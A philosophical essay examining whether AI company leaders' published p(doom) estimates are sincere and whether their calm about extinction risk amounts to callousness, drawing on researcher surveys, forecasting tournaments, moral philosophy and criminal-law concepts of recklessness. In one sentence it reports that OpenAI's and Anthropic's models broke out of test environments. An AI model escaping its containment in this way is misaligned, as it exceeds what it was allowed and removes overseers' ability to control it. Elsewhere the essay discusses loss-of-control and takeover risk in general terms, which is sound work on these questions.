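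A gut feeling is still a belief, but a vague one. Someone reporting a gut feeling will probably prefer round numbers and wide ranges, give different answers when the question is reworded, and still find some numbers plainly wrong. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is a good example. So is Hinton's BBC interview in September 2026. A Chinese account of it, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reports that he thought 10% was not unreasonable and that nobody knew how to arrive at a sensible figure, but that an estimate of only 1% would be silly. He believed the risk was well above 1%, though he couldn't defend 10% over 15%.

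Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and gave random groups different versions of the extinction question. All the versions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none of the results is a figure for extinction alone.

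| Version of the question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes this within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| AI causes this, no deadline | 16.2% | 5% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes this, no deadline | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, yet the group asked only about loss of control (last row) gave the highest estimates. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself. But the order makes sense if respondents were answering from a feeling, and the words "inability to control" made that feeling stronger.

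In the same survey, about 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as extinction. An executive's cheerful manner is therefore poor evidence that he doesn't believe the number he gives.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, tested whether argument could bring such numbers closer together. One group had 80 experts, 32 of them in AI and the rest in fields such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. The other had "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and then exchanged arguments with the other group, with rewards for being persuasive. The organisers published the results in 2023. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives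 the medians for all causes by 2100. The experts' medians were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

In a follow-up in the spring of 2023, the organisers brought together 22 people who were either especially worried or especially sceptical about AI. The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, months of debate narrowed the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. This counts somewhat against the idea that people pick these numbers on a whim, since a whim should be easier to give up. It doesn't show which group was right.

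Members of the public, by contrast, seem to have had almost no stable estimate. The organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages. When the organisers showed the same people examples of very small probabilities and asked for odds such as "1 in a million", their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. The examples may have caused some of the drop. Nobody has shown an effect nearly this large among AI experts, but a person who thinks in whole percentages may never consider a probability as small as one in ten thousand.

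Newer figures are no closer together. By March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three percentage points of that to AI. In the same month, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event on the subject. Attendees had chosen to come, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered a question that added the word "unimpeded", so the figure doesn't show that the average estimate has tripled since 2023. Experts may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

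By comparison, the 10% to 25% that company leaders give is high but not unusual. In Grace and colleagues' survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't run a frontier company, spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). If the leaders had inflated their figures to impress investors, we would expect independent scientists to give much lower ones. Many don't, although the superforecasters, who also had no product to sell, did.

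### Ten per cent as a way of saying "serious"

Hinton has since used his figure differently. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the *Guardian* asked him about Huang's criticism in October 2026, he replied that he was not predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. He said that if someone told you there was a 10% possibility of a bus crashing, "you wouldn't get on".

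A person who uses a number in this way wants one large enough to alarm people but small enough to leave hope, and 10% fits well. He should also be willing to use a phrase instead. Ibrahim, a careful executive, said "not zero" rather than pick a number, though that signals much less. Amodei's dislike of the term p(doom) partly fits too, but he kept giving percentages when interviewers pressed him.

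Some evidence suggests that 10% has become the stock answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the no-deadline question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. Models learn from human writing, so they most likely picked up a conventional figure. Someone who has heard "10%" at work for years might likewise repeat it as the respectable answer without ever asking himself whether he believes it.

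But the bus comparison only works if the number is roughly right. People board buses every day because the chance of a crash on any one trip is tiny. If Hinton thought the risk from AI was that small, the comparison would be misleading. So a speaker who uses 10% as a signal is still committed to the claim that the risk is far too large to accept in ordinary life, and that belief is enough to support the charge of callousness.

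### Signs of sincere belief

A person who sincerely believes the risk is 10% or 20% should say much the same thing in private as in public and from one year to the next. He should be able to say which outcomes he means and be willing to give something up to lower the risk.

The evidence that the numbers express real beliefs is fairly good for senior researchers. Christiano gives different outcomes different probabilities, Hubinger's warnings have been consistent for years, and Coxon's report of private fear suggests that public statements may understate the worry. The evidence is more mixed for company heads. Amodei's range hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, while Altman's public view went from pessimistic to optimistic and back.

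Many critics would reply that we should judge what the speakers believe by what they do. *The Economics of p(doom)* says that Altman, Amodei and Musk have given estimates of about 10–25% but "nevertheless stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development". On this view, people who believed there was a one-in-five chance of disaster would stop developing AI.

Continuing to build is evidence that the speakers don't believe their numbers only if they care about the outcome. A person who believed the number and didn't care would also carry on, and so would a person who believed it, cared a great deal, and thought that stopping would make things worse because of what competitors would do. A critic who cites continued building as proof that the leaders are bluffing can't also cite it as proof that they are indifferent to a catastrophe they expect. People can sincerely hold the view about competitors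 even if it doesn't justify building.

Financial interest makes sincerity harder to judge, because it can shape what a person honestly believes. SFU's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, flags people who lead or co-founded frontier companies as having a conflict of interest, with the note that this is "not an accusation of dishonesty". These leaders have a motive to believe that the technology is tremendously powerful, which could raise their estimates, and another to believe that their own companies can handle it, which could lower them.

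### Amodei and the "grim cosmic dice"

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei objected to the idea, which a single percentage suggests, that the risk from AI is fixed. He writes that people have sometimes imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. He thinks this is fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. "With the right choices," he says of the risks, "we can make them very small." Whether humans lose control of a model, for instance, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

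As a point about probability, this is correct. A headline figure is an average over the ways things might go, with each weighted by how likely it is. Suppose Cara and Dan both think there is a 75% chance that companies and governments will be careful with advanced AI and a 25% chance that they will be hasty. Cara thinks the risk of extinction is 2% if they are careful and 34% if they are hasty. Dan thinks it's 9% and 13%. Their headline figures are

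0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.10 for Cara, and

0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.10 for Dan.

Cara and Dan will both tell an interviewer "10%". But Cara believes that care would remove nearly all the danger, while Dan believes that being careful rather than hasty would remove less than a third of it. Cara has a strong reason to work on safety or to lobby for regulation. Dan has a stronger reason to oppose building the technology, since he believes even the careful version carries a 9% risk.

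Real forecasts differ in a similar way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before so many people died. Pichai was counting on roughly that kind of response when he called himself an optimist.

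The scenarios in that survey concern the pace of progress, which builders only partly control, and worlds with rapid progress may differ from slow ones in other ways. The fivefold gap therefore doesn't measure how much a slowdown would help. Still, the experts clearly didn't regard the risk as fixed.

Amodei's objection answers one version of the complaint against him, that he is calmly gambling with everyone's life. Critics who say this overlook the possibility that he is trying to change the odds and is calm because he thinks he can.

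But his argument makes the number harder to excuse, because a builder of AI who says 25% is partly saying that he expects builders to behave badly. Suppose that "very small" means 1%, and that Amodei still holds his 25% from September 2025. Even if the wrong choices made catastrophe certain, he would have to put the chance of those choices at about 24%, and if they made catastrophe only 50% likely, at about 49%. He may mainly have his competitors or governments in mind. Yet he runs one of the few companies whose choices matter most, and he admits in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

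He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a very demanding condition, because someone could believe that safe AI is possible but that the industry will probably fail to build it, and still not have to stop.

### Answerable either way

A company leader who means his number has to explain why he keeps building something that he thinks has a one-in-ten or one-in-four chance of ending in catastrophe. He has to explain this even if he calls the number a gut feeling or a signal, because he still believes that the danger is grave. Only a leader who never believed in the danger can avoid that question, but he has to answer for frightening billions of people, for the sake of publicity or investment, by telling them that they and their children may die.

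## What is callousness, and can it be read from a remark?

Cal Newport wrote two of the angriest essays about the September 2026 posts, although he doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligence. On 9 September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) accused several Anthropic employees of building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and then declaring that they had "no interest in stopping". The next day, he complained that they had "casually announced" that the AI they were building could kill billions of people.

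### Newport's case

Newport's argument rests on four premises: the staff believe their product could kill everyone, they believe they probably can't prevent this, they have said they won't stop, and stopping would cost the companies little. In his view, the danger comes from one narrow kind of system: AI agents that have hacking tools, few limits on what they will do, and days to run without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could drop such agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He concludes that the companies are acting "with disregard for the safety of the general public".

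The first premise is well supported. The second goes slightly beyond Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet. The third misreports what people said. Neither Hubinger nor Marks mentions stopping in the posts Newport quotes. Both men still worked at Anthropic, so Newport could reasonably infer that they meant to carry on, but he presents this inference as something they announced. Much of the shock in his version comes from imagining people saying this openly.

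The fourth premise depends on Newport's guess that Hubinger had this narrow kind of agent in mind, but Hubinger's post was about superintelligence. If the staff think the danger comes from AI that is far more capable in general, giving up hacking agents wouldn't remove it. They would have to give up the company's main work, which would be very expensive.

Newport's disbelief in superintelligence weakens his case less than one might expect, because a person can be callous about a danger that isn't real. If a man points a gun at a stranger, believing it is loaded, and pulls the trigger, he shows how little he cares about the stranger even if the gun is empty.

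Newport thinks the staff came to be like this because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to the most powerful technology ever "tend to care less about the damage" they do on the way. To test that, we need to know what caring about a harm involves.

### Indifference to an evil

The word "callous" comes from the Latin for hardened skin, and a callous person isn't hurt by what ought to hurt. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends an account of virtue and vice that explains this in his book *Virtue, Vice, and Value*, and outlines it in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*. He starts from the claim that some things, such as pleasure and knowledge, are good, and others, such as suffering, are evil. On his view, virtues are fitting attitudes to these things, and vices are unfitting ones. Enjoying another person's suffering is malice, and being unmoved by it is callousness. The attitude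 should also be in proportion to its object, so it is worse to be unmoved by a stranger's agony than by a stranger's headache.

Hurka puts selfishness in a separate group, the vices of disproportion. A selfish person may care about other people's suffering, but he cares much more about some smaller good of his own. Newport's theory about the race seems to describe this vice. A researcher who dreads extinction but dreads losing to a rival more isn't indifferent to extinction, though his priorities are badly wrong. In everyday English we'd probably still call him callous if the disproportion were large enough, and "a failure to care enough" covers both indifference and disproportion.

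On Hurka's account, a person can be against an evil by wishing that it won't happen, working to prevent it, or feeling pain at the thought of it. An executive who feels nothing when he says "20%" but spends his days trying to reduce the risk is therefore not indifferent, even if he sounds it.

An act can also be vicious without showing that the person who did it is vicious. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, quotes Hurka's example of a passer-by who sees someone kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it. The passer-by would call the kick vicious without first asking whether the person makes a habit of it. Similarly, a remark can be callous even if the speaker is generally kind, and an interview without callous remarks doesn't rule out that the speaker is callous.

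Indifference can also be a failure to notice. Lillehammer (2017), in *The nature and ethics of indifference*, gives the example of a colleague's pain. I might be indifferent to it because I never think about it, or because I'm aware of it and don't care. People who estimate the probability of extinction have given it at least some thought, so the complaint against them has to be that they don't care.

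### Resentment and its excuses

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) explained why other people's indifference bothers us so much. If someone treads on his hand while trying to help him, it may hurt just as much as if they did it "in contemptuous disregard of my existence". But he would resent the second person in a way he wouldn't resent the first. We demand "some degree of goodwill or regard" from people who deal with us, and we feel resentment when we don't get it.

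People can reasonably resent someone who puts their lives at risk without asking them, even though superintelligence hasn't hurt anyone yet. Strawson also points out that the injury sometimes lies mainly in the attitude, as with deliberate rudeness. A flippant remark about everyone's death can therefore wrong the people who hear it even if it makes nobody's death more likely.

Some excuses remove resentment by showing that the person had goodwill after all. One is "He didn't know", which people who state a p(doom) can no longer use. Strawson also lists "It was the only way" and "They left him no alternative". The usual defence of the AI companies, that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway, is an excuse of this sort. In such cases, Strawson says, the person had "reluctantly" to cause the injury, for reasons that acceptably override the reluctance. A cheerful tone makes the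 reluctance harder to believe, though it has no bearing on whether the reasons are good. Tone may matter even to listeners who half accept the defence because they want some sign that the company would rather not be doing this.

Strawson contrasts these excuses with pleas such as "He's only a child", which present the person as someone from whom we can't expect ordinary regard. Newport comes close to making such a plea when he calls the staff "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". Yet he also tells his readers they should be angry. If the staff really couldn't act any better, his case for resenting them would be weaker, though he would still have a good case for regulating them.

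### Responsibility for missing feelings

An executive who feels nothing about extinction probably didn't choose that. He may have an even temperament, or he may have repeated his probability estimate so often that it no longer means much to him. Whether we can blame him depends on whether people can be responsible for things they didn't choose.

In *Involuntary Sins*, Robert Adams (1985) argues that people can be blamed for faults they can't switch off at will. His examples include unjust anger, contempt, and "the lack of a hearty concern" for other people's welfare, as well as some failures of attention, such as not noticing signs of what other people feel.

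Adams argues that we can blame people for such states even if they didn't bring them about by earlier choices. Suppose you realise that you resent someone who made great sacrifices for you, and you look for the earlier choice that was the real fault. Perhaps you treated her badly, but you did that because you were already ungrateful. Perhaps you failed to struggle against your ingratitude, but you hadn't noticed it because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about knowing the truth, which is another fault you didn't choose. Adams thinks the search keeps leading back to involuntary faults. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because to say truthfully that someone is incapable of gratitude is already to criticise him morally.

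Angela Smith (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. She replies to David Shoemaker, who thinks that our moral practices involve three kinds of responsibility. Smith defends a single kind, in which being responsible for an attitude means that other people can properly ask you to justify it. It would be silly to ask someone to justify a headache, but it makes sense to ask an executive why a 20% chance of catastrophe doesn't trouble him. On Smith's view he is answerable for his calm, but he might have a decent answer, for example that he was troubled for years and found that it made his decisions worse.

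Many philosophers reject this because they think it is unfair to blame people for what they can't control, and feelings are mostly beyond our control. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, calls these philosophers volitionists and their opponents, including Smith, attributionists. Attributionists think lack of control excuses a person only if it shows that what he did doesn't reflect his value judgments. Levy sides with the volitionists. He thinks a missing feeling may be a flaw in a person without being something that person is to blame for.

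Portmore takes a position in between in *Control, Attitudes, and Accountability*. He agrees that we are accountable only for what we control, but he doesn't think this control has to be the kind we have over deliberate actions. In his view, beliefs and desires can count as under our control if they respond to reasons. An executive who would become alarmed if given good reason may therefore be accountable for his calm, even though he can't become alarmed at will.

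This dispute matters less to the AI companies than to moral philosophy. If the volitionists are right, critics can't blame an executive for feeling nothing, but they can still blame him for a joke he chose to make or a model he chose to train. On Adams's and Smith's views, they can also blame him for his lack of concern.

### Indifference in what people do

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff uses the term "practical indifference" for an attitude that an action itself displays. He thinks it's a mistake to look for indifference in a person's feelings. In his example, a bridegroom misses his wedding because he is in the pub with friends and it slips his mind. He may have felt no coldness towards his bride and may be horrified when he remembers. But Duff argues that his forgetting shows he didn't care about her, because he couldn't have forgotten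 if he had cared at all.

Duff argues mainly that a person can be reckless without being aware of the risk. He discusses a robber who hits his victim on the head with a piece of wood and kills him, perhaps without realizing that the blow could be fatal. Duff thinks the robber was still reckless, because only someone to whom the victim's life meant nothing could fail to notice the risk. Duff (2019) restated the point more generally, saying that failing to see a risk can show the same fault in a person's reasoning as taking it knowingly.

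AI leaders who quote a p(doom) have plainly noticed the risk. Duff thinks people show reckless indifference most clearly when they knowingly create a risk, which seems to count against these leaders. But he doesn't think every unreasonable risk shows it. He imagines throwing debris off a roof he is repairing, aware that someone might be walking below but thinking it unlikely. If the debris hits someone, he is to blame, but he hasn't shown "utter disregard" for other people's safety, because the harm was improbable and the danger was a side effect of an innocent job. The head of a frontier AI company could make much the same argument about a 10% risk of extinction. The comparison is strained, though, because a roofer can shout a warning or look over the edge, and the most harm he could do is kill a passer-by.

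If actions alone display the attitude, as Duff holds, we can't say that a person took a terrible risk while caring a great deal about the people he endangered. Yet such people seem to exist. Duff might reply that they didn't care in the way that matters, but that starts to look like a decision about how to use the word.

### Recklessness and "extreme indifference" in law

American criminal law defines some of these ideas, and many of the definitions are based on the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. H2O's *Appendix*, part of an online law casebook, reproduces the Code's text. A person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He acts negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. Newport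 calls OpenAI's experiments with hacking agents "reckless" and, two paragraphs later, "negligent". Under the Code these are different faults, and someone who has publicly estimated a risk can hardly claim he overlooked it.

The Code gives no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. It makes justification depend on the purpose of the act and on what the person knew, so a surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if it is also the patient's best chance. Surgeons normally get the patient's consent, however, which weakens the comparison an AI executive might draw if he believes that his technology will cure most diseases.

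Recklessness can even amount to murder. According to H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, this happens when a person kills recklessly "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". One of Simons' examples is a person who plays Russian roulette with someone else. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of death on the first pull is

1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%,

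which is in the middle of the range that AI leaders have given for catastrophe. A risk can therefore be well below 50% and still show extreme indifference. But Russian roulette achieves nothing, and that is a large part of why we condemn it. Simons also notes that anyone who drives 700,000 miles in a lifetime can expect to damage someone's property, and nobody thinks that this makes driving wrong. The probability has to be weighed against the reason for taking the risk.

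Ordinary listeners may not give the probability much weight. Simons describes an experiment in which Francis Shen and colleagues asked people to sort crimes by the Code's categories. Participants could tell deliberate harm from harm that the offender merely knew he would cause, but they couldn't reliably tell knowing from reckless harm, which differ in how likely the offender thought the harm was. Simons suggests that people may not see why a higher risk should matter so much. If so, some of the public may have judged Hubinger's "more than 10%" nearly as harshly as they would have "almost certainly".

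These legal definitions are useful only as an analogy. No court has applied them to people who build AI while predicting that it may kill everyone. The murder provision applies only after someone has died, and no court would remain to apply it after human extinction.

The Code also has a version of "It was the only way", which justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a greater evil. But someone charged with a crime of recklessness can't use this defence if he was reckless in creating the situation that forced the choice, or in judging that his conduct was necessary. Negligence on either point rules out the defence only for crimes that require no more than negligence. By analogy, "we have to build it because of the race" is a better excuse for a company that tried to avoid the race than for one that recklessly helped to start it.

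### Two drivers

Erin and Frank each drive a minibus with ten passengers. Each takes an icy mountain road to save an hour, without telling the passengers about the danger. Each believes the bus has a 10% chance of skidding off the edge and killing everyone on board. Erin is pale and feels sick the whole way, while Frank whistles. Both buses arrive safely.

| Account | Erin, shaken | Frank, cheerful |
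|---|---|---|
| Hurka | Cares about the passengers, but far too little compared with saving an hour | Callous, if the cheerfulness is real |
| Strawson | The passengers can resent the risk | They can resent the risk and also his apparent disregard for them |
| Adams and Smith | To blame for the drive | To blame for the drive and answerable for his lack of concern |
| Levy's volitionists | To blame for choosing the road | Equally to blame, since he didn't choose his mood |
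| Duff | Practically indifferent | Practically indifferent |
| Model Penal Code, by analogy | Reckless | Reckless |

Nobody in the table excuses Erin. Under the conventional legal definition, as Duff explains it, a person can be reckless while regretting the risk and hoping that nothing happens. Erin's distress did not reduce the risk to her passengers, who faced the same one-in-ten chance of death as Frank's.

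Erin's distress counts somewhat in her favor, though one might think she behaved worse because she could feel how serious the danger was and still put saving an hour first. Her distress shows that her passengers' lives matter to her, even if not enough, and makes her more likely to turn back if the road gets worse. Adams gives people some credit for struggling against a bad attitude if they do so for good reasons. He would presumably give Erin less if she had been just as upset on every trip for ten years and had never taken the safe road.

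Now suppose that each bus is carrying a child who will die without reaching the hospital on the other side, that the pass is the only way, and that all the passengers have agreed to go. Both drivers are then probably justified, and neither is reckless. Frank may still be callous, if he wouldn't much mind going over the edge with ten people on board. But the passengers can't tell that from his whistling, because he may be as frightened as Erin and whistling to keep the child calm.

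The drivers are also risking their own lives, as AI leaders are, and Duff thinks this can be relevant. In one of his cases, a sailor goes to steal rum from the ship's store, lights a match, and burns the ship down. Since the fire endangered the sailor too, it is easier to believe that he overlooked the danger than that he didn't care about it. This argument doesn't apply to Erin and Frank, because they know the risk. Sharing it shows, at most, that they treat their passengers no worse than themselves. Even if Frank is willing to risk his own life, that doesn't entitle him to risk the lives of ten other people.

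### How much a remark reveals

A remark can be good evidence of callousness when its content expresses the attitude. If Larry Page did dismiss efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental, a listener hardly needs to consider his tone. But most of the disputed remarks only state a risk, and listeners infer indifference from how the speaker stated it.

It is possible to work out roughly how strong that inference is. Suppose a listener starts by thinking that there is a 20% chance that a certain executive is indifferent to extinction. Suppose also that indifferent executives would sound flippant 60% of the time when the subject comes up, and caring ones 30% of the time, because caring people also make nervous jokes and fall back on office slang. These figures are invented, but they are fairly generous to the critics. If the listener hears the executive once, and he is flippant, the probability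 that he is indifferent becomes

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%.

That is a real increase, but it is still twice as likely that he cares.

In practice the public rarely hears one randomly chosen remark. Suppose the executive has talked about extinction ten times and journalists repeat the most flippant thing he said. The chance of at least one flippant remark in ten, treating each occasion as independent, is

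1 − 0.40¹⁰ ≈ 99.99% if he is indifferent, and

1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 97% if he cares.

Almost everyone will have said something flippant after ten remarks, so hearing about one flippant remark raises the probability that the speaker is callous only from 20% to about 20.5%. Knowing that all ten were flippant would be much stronger evidence.

Sober remarks are also weak evidence of whether a speaker is callous, particularly when press officers may have helped prepare them. Neither sober nor casual remarks help determine whether the risk is justified.

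### Better evidence

Duff suggests that a jury could ask why a person failed to notice an obvious risk, if not because he didn't care about it. A critic of the AI companies could similarly ask why someone who believes this number goes on doing this work, if not because he doesn't care about the danger. But he may think that rivals would do worse, or that the benefits outweigh the danger, or he may be fooling himself because he enjoys the job. The critic has to show that these explanations are less plausible than indifference, and evidence about conduct is much more useful for this than a recording of an interview.

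**Attention.** People usually find out about things they care about. Simons thinks a manufacturer that never studies its product's dangers, because it is in a hurry to sell, is more to blame than one that studies them thoroughly but slightly misjudges them. Stating a p(doom) is some evidence that the speaker has studied the danger, though not much if he can't say which outcomes it covers. Paying for research that might embarrass his own company, and reading the results before approving the next model, would be stronger evidence. Avoiding such research would count heavily against him. If a courier suspects that a locked box contains drugs, has the key, and chooses not to open it, many courts treat him as though he knew what was inside.

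A critic can also reasonably ask what someone has given up. Drake Thomas's statement that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival is moving, but nobody has offered him that trade. Coxon did give something up by leaving two months before his first Anthropic shares were due. That doesn't show that the people who stayed care less, since they may honestly believe they do more good inside. Safety work that also makes a product easier to sell is ambiguous evidence. A company gives clearer evidence when it delays a profitable release or supports a rule that would bind it as well as its rivals. Support for such a rule is especially telling from a leader who says he builds AI only because others would, since the rule would remove that reason. If he opposes every version of it, a critic can fairly doubt that the race was his reason.

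**Response to new evidence.** A person who cares about a danger should change what he does when it turns out to be worse than he thought. Duff makes a similar point about parents. A distracted parent may miss a child's sudden illness, but failing to notice an obvious need for a long time starts to look like indifference. What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after their models broke out of test environments is better evidence about their leaders than how they sounded in September. If an executive's p(doom) rises from 10% to 25% while his release dates, safety budget and lobbying stay the same, he might still have an explanation, but he should be able to give it in detail.

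## What would it be fitting to feel about one's own estimate?

A critic who calls an executive's calm callous assumes that some other feeling would suit the estimate better. Fear is the obvious candidate, perhaps along with grief for what people could lose and, in someone who builds the technology, something closer to guilt. Philosophers have written a good deal about when such feelings are fitting, but mostly about ordinary cases, such as a road accident or a rival's promotion.

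### Accurate fear and useful fear

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson examine what people mean when they call an emotion appropriate. One meaning is that the emotion is fitting, that is, it presents its object accurately. Envy is fitting if your rival has something good that you lack, even if it would be petty to feel it. The fallacy is to conclude that an emotion is inaccurate because feeling it would be wrong. Yao, who would tie fit more closely to virtue, still calls the paper canonical.

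Fear fits danger, which *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) describes as a probability of harm to something of value. So if there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, fear of it is fitting, even if frightened people make worse decisions. *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) gives the example of a scuba diver in trouble whose panic drives her to escape but makes her less likely to reach the surface safely.

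Whether it is admirable to feel afraid is a further question. According to a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, virtuous people won't fear everything that is fearsome. Paytas (2021) goes further in *Be not afraid* and sees an excellence in people who risk harm out of duty or love and have no fear to overcome.

People usually defend calm as useful ("panic doesn't help") or as a mark of good character ("a leader has to keep a clear head"). Both defences may be true, but neither shows that there is nothing to fear, and someone who has just put the chance of extinction at 10% can hardly claim that. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan has discussed a parallel argument about political anger, in which critics concede that the anger is fitting but object that it does no good. She thinks they need to explain why usefulness should take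 priority.

### How much fear fits a 10% chance?

Even when fear is the right kind of response, it can be too strong or too weak. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines learning that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feeling only a slight twinge, like the one he might feel when his niece looks likely to stub her toe in a playground. He thinks the twinge is too weak to be fitting, and that feeling nothing would be unfitting for the same reason.

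Anxiety can be fitting even when the probability is low. In another of Fritz's cases, someone enters you against your will in a lottery with 1,000 slips of paper. If your slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting, and Fritz thinks it still would be with 100,000 slips. A 10% chance of extinction is a hundred times the chance of being drawn in the 1,000-slip lottery, and extinction would include the speaker's own death.

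It is much harder to say how much fear would be enough. The simplest rule would make fear proportional to expected harm, and it quickly becomes useless. If a 10% chance of one stranger's death merits one unit of worry, a 10% chance that everybody dies merits 8.2 billion units. Someone who puts extinction at only 0.001% still faces

0.00001 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000 expected deaths,

which is also far beyond what anyone can feel in proportion. The rule therefore tells the person at 0.001% and the person at 25% to do the same thing, which is to be as terrified as they can.

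No human feeling could match a 10% chance of extinction in that sense, so it would be silly to blame an executive for falling short. But people can meet a weaker requirement, which is to fear greater dangers at least as much as smaller ones. An executive who gives extinction a 20% chance but worries more about a competitor's next release doesn't meet even this weaker requirement.

The size of an emotion also depends on more than how it feels. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, argues that an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately and the person has good reason to have the motivation it brings. The strength of that motivation matters, as does how much it holds the person's attention and interrupts what he is doing. One of Mason's examples is a woman whose guilt correctly represents what she did as very grave but who has only a weak desire to make amends, so her guilt is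 too small.

A leader who describes extinction in suitably dreadful terms and then turns back to the product launch looks rather like her. But a calm leader might come close to a fitting response if the danger governs what he attends to and tries to do. He would still fall short of fear as D'Arms and Jacobson describe it. In a passage that Mason quotes, they call something dangerous when it is likely enough and bad enough to merit "one's complete and immediate attention on avoiding the threat". Nobody can spend ten years giving AI the kind of attention people can give a snake.

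Fritz thinks that almost everyone does better to feel less anxiety than is fitting, because the world contains so many uncertain bad outcomes that anyone who felt all the anxiety they merit would be miserable. That excuses most people who read about p(doom) and then go to work. But Fritz grants that anxiety can be worthwhile when a person is well placed to affect the outcome, because anxious people gather information and take more care over risks. Few people are better placed to affect whether AI causes extinction than the head of a frontier company, so the excuse is weaker for them.

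Fear also doesn't stop being fitting because the number has become familiar. Fritz imagines waiting from morning until midnight to hear whether a loved one has survived an operation unharmed. More anxiety may be fitting at midnight than at noon, even though the person waiting has known about the danger all day.

An AI executive might reply that he is calm because he has the danger under control. *Fear beyond danger* offers some support for this, arguing that fear responds to what is unsafe, which depends partly on whether the danger is under control. A snake handler and a hiker can face the same snake, and only the hiker needs to be afraid. But a p(doom) normally accounts for the chance that people will manage to control AI. If the executive's figure is still 10% after he has allowed for his company's skill, he can't cite that skill again to explain why 10% doesn't frighten him.

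### The loss of people one will never meet

Most leaders who talk about extinction could expect to die in it. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) explains why the end of humanity should distress people even if it comes too late to hurt them. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most of us would be horrified, and that many of our projects would lose their point. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might well stop, since the work may take generations. He borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to show that this reaction isn't only grief for friends and children who would die early. In the novel, humanity becomes infertile, so it will die out without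 anyone dying early. Scheffler expects this would also cause widespread apathy and despair. He concludes that the survival of strangers who don't yet exist matters to us more than we realise, and in some ways more than our own.

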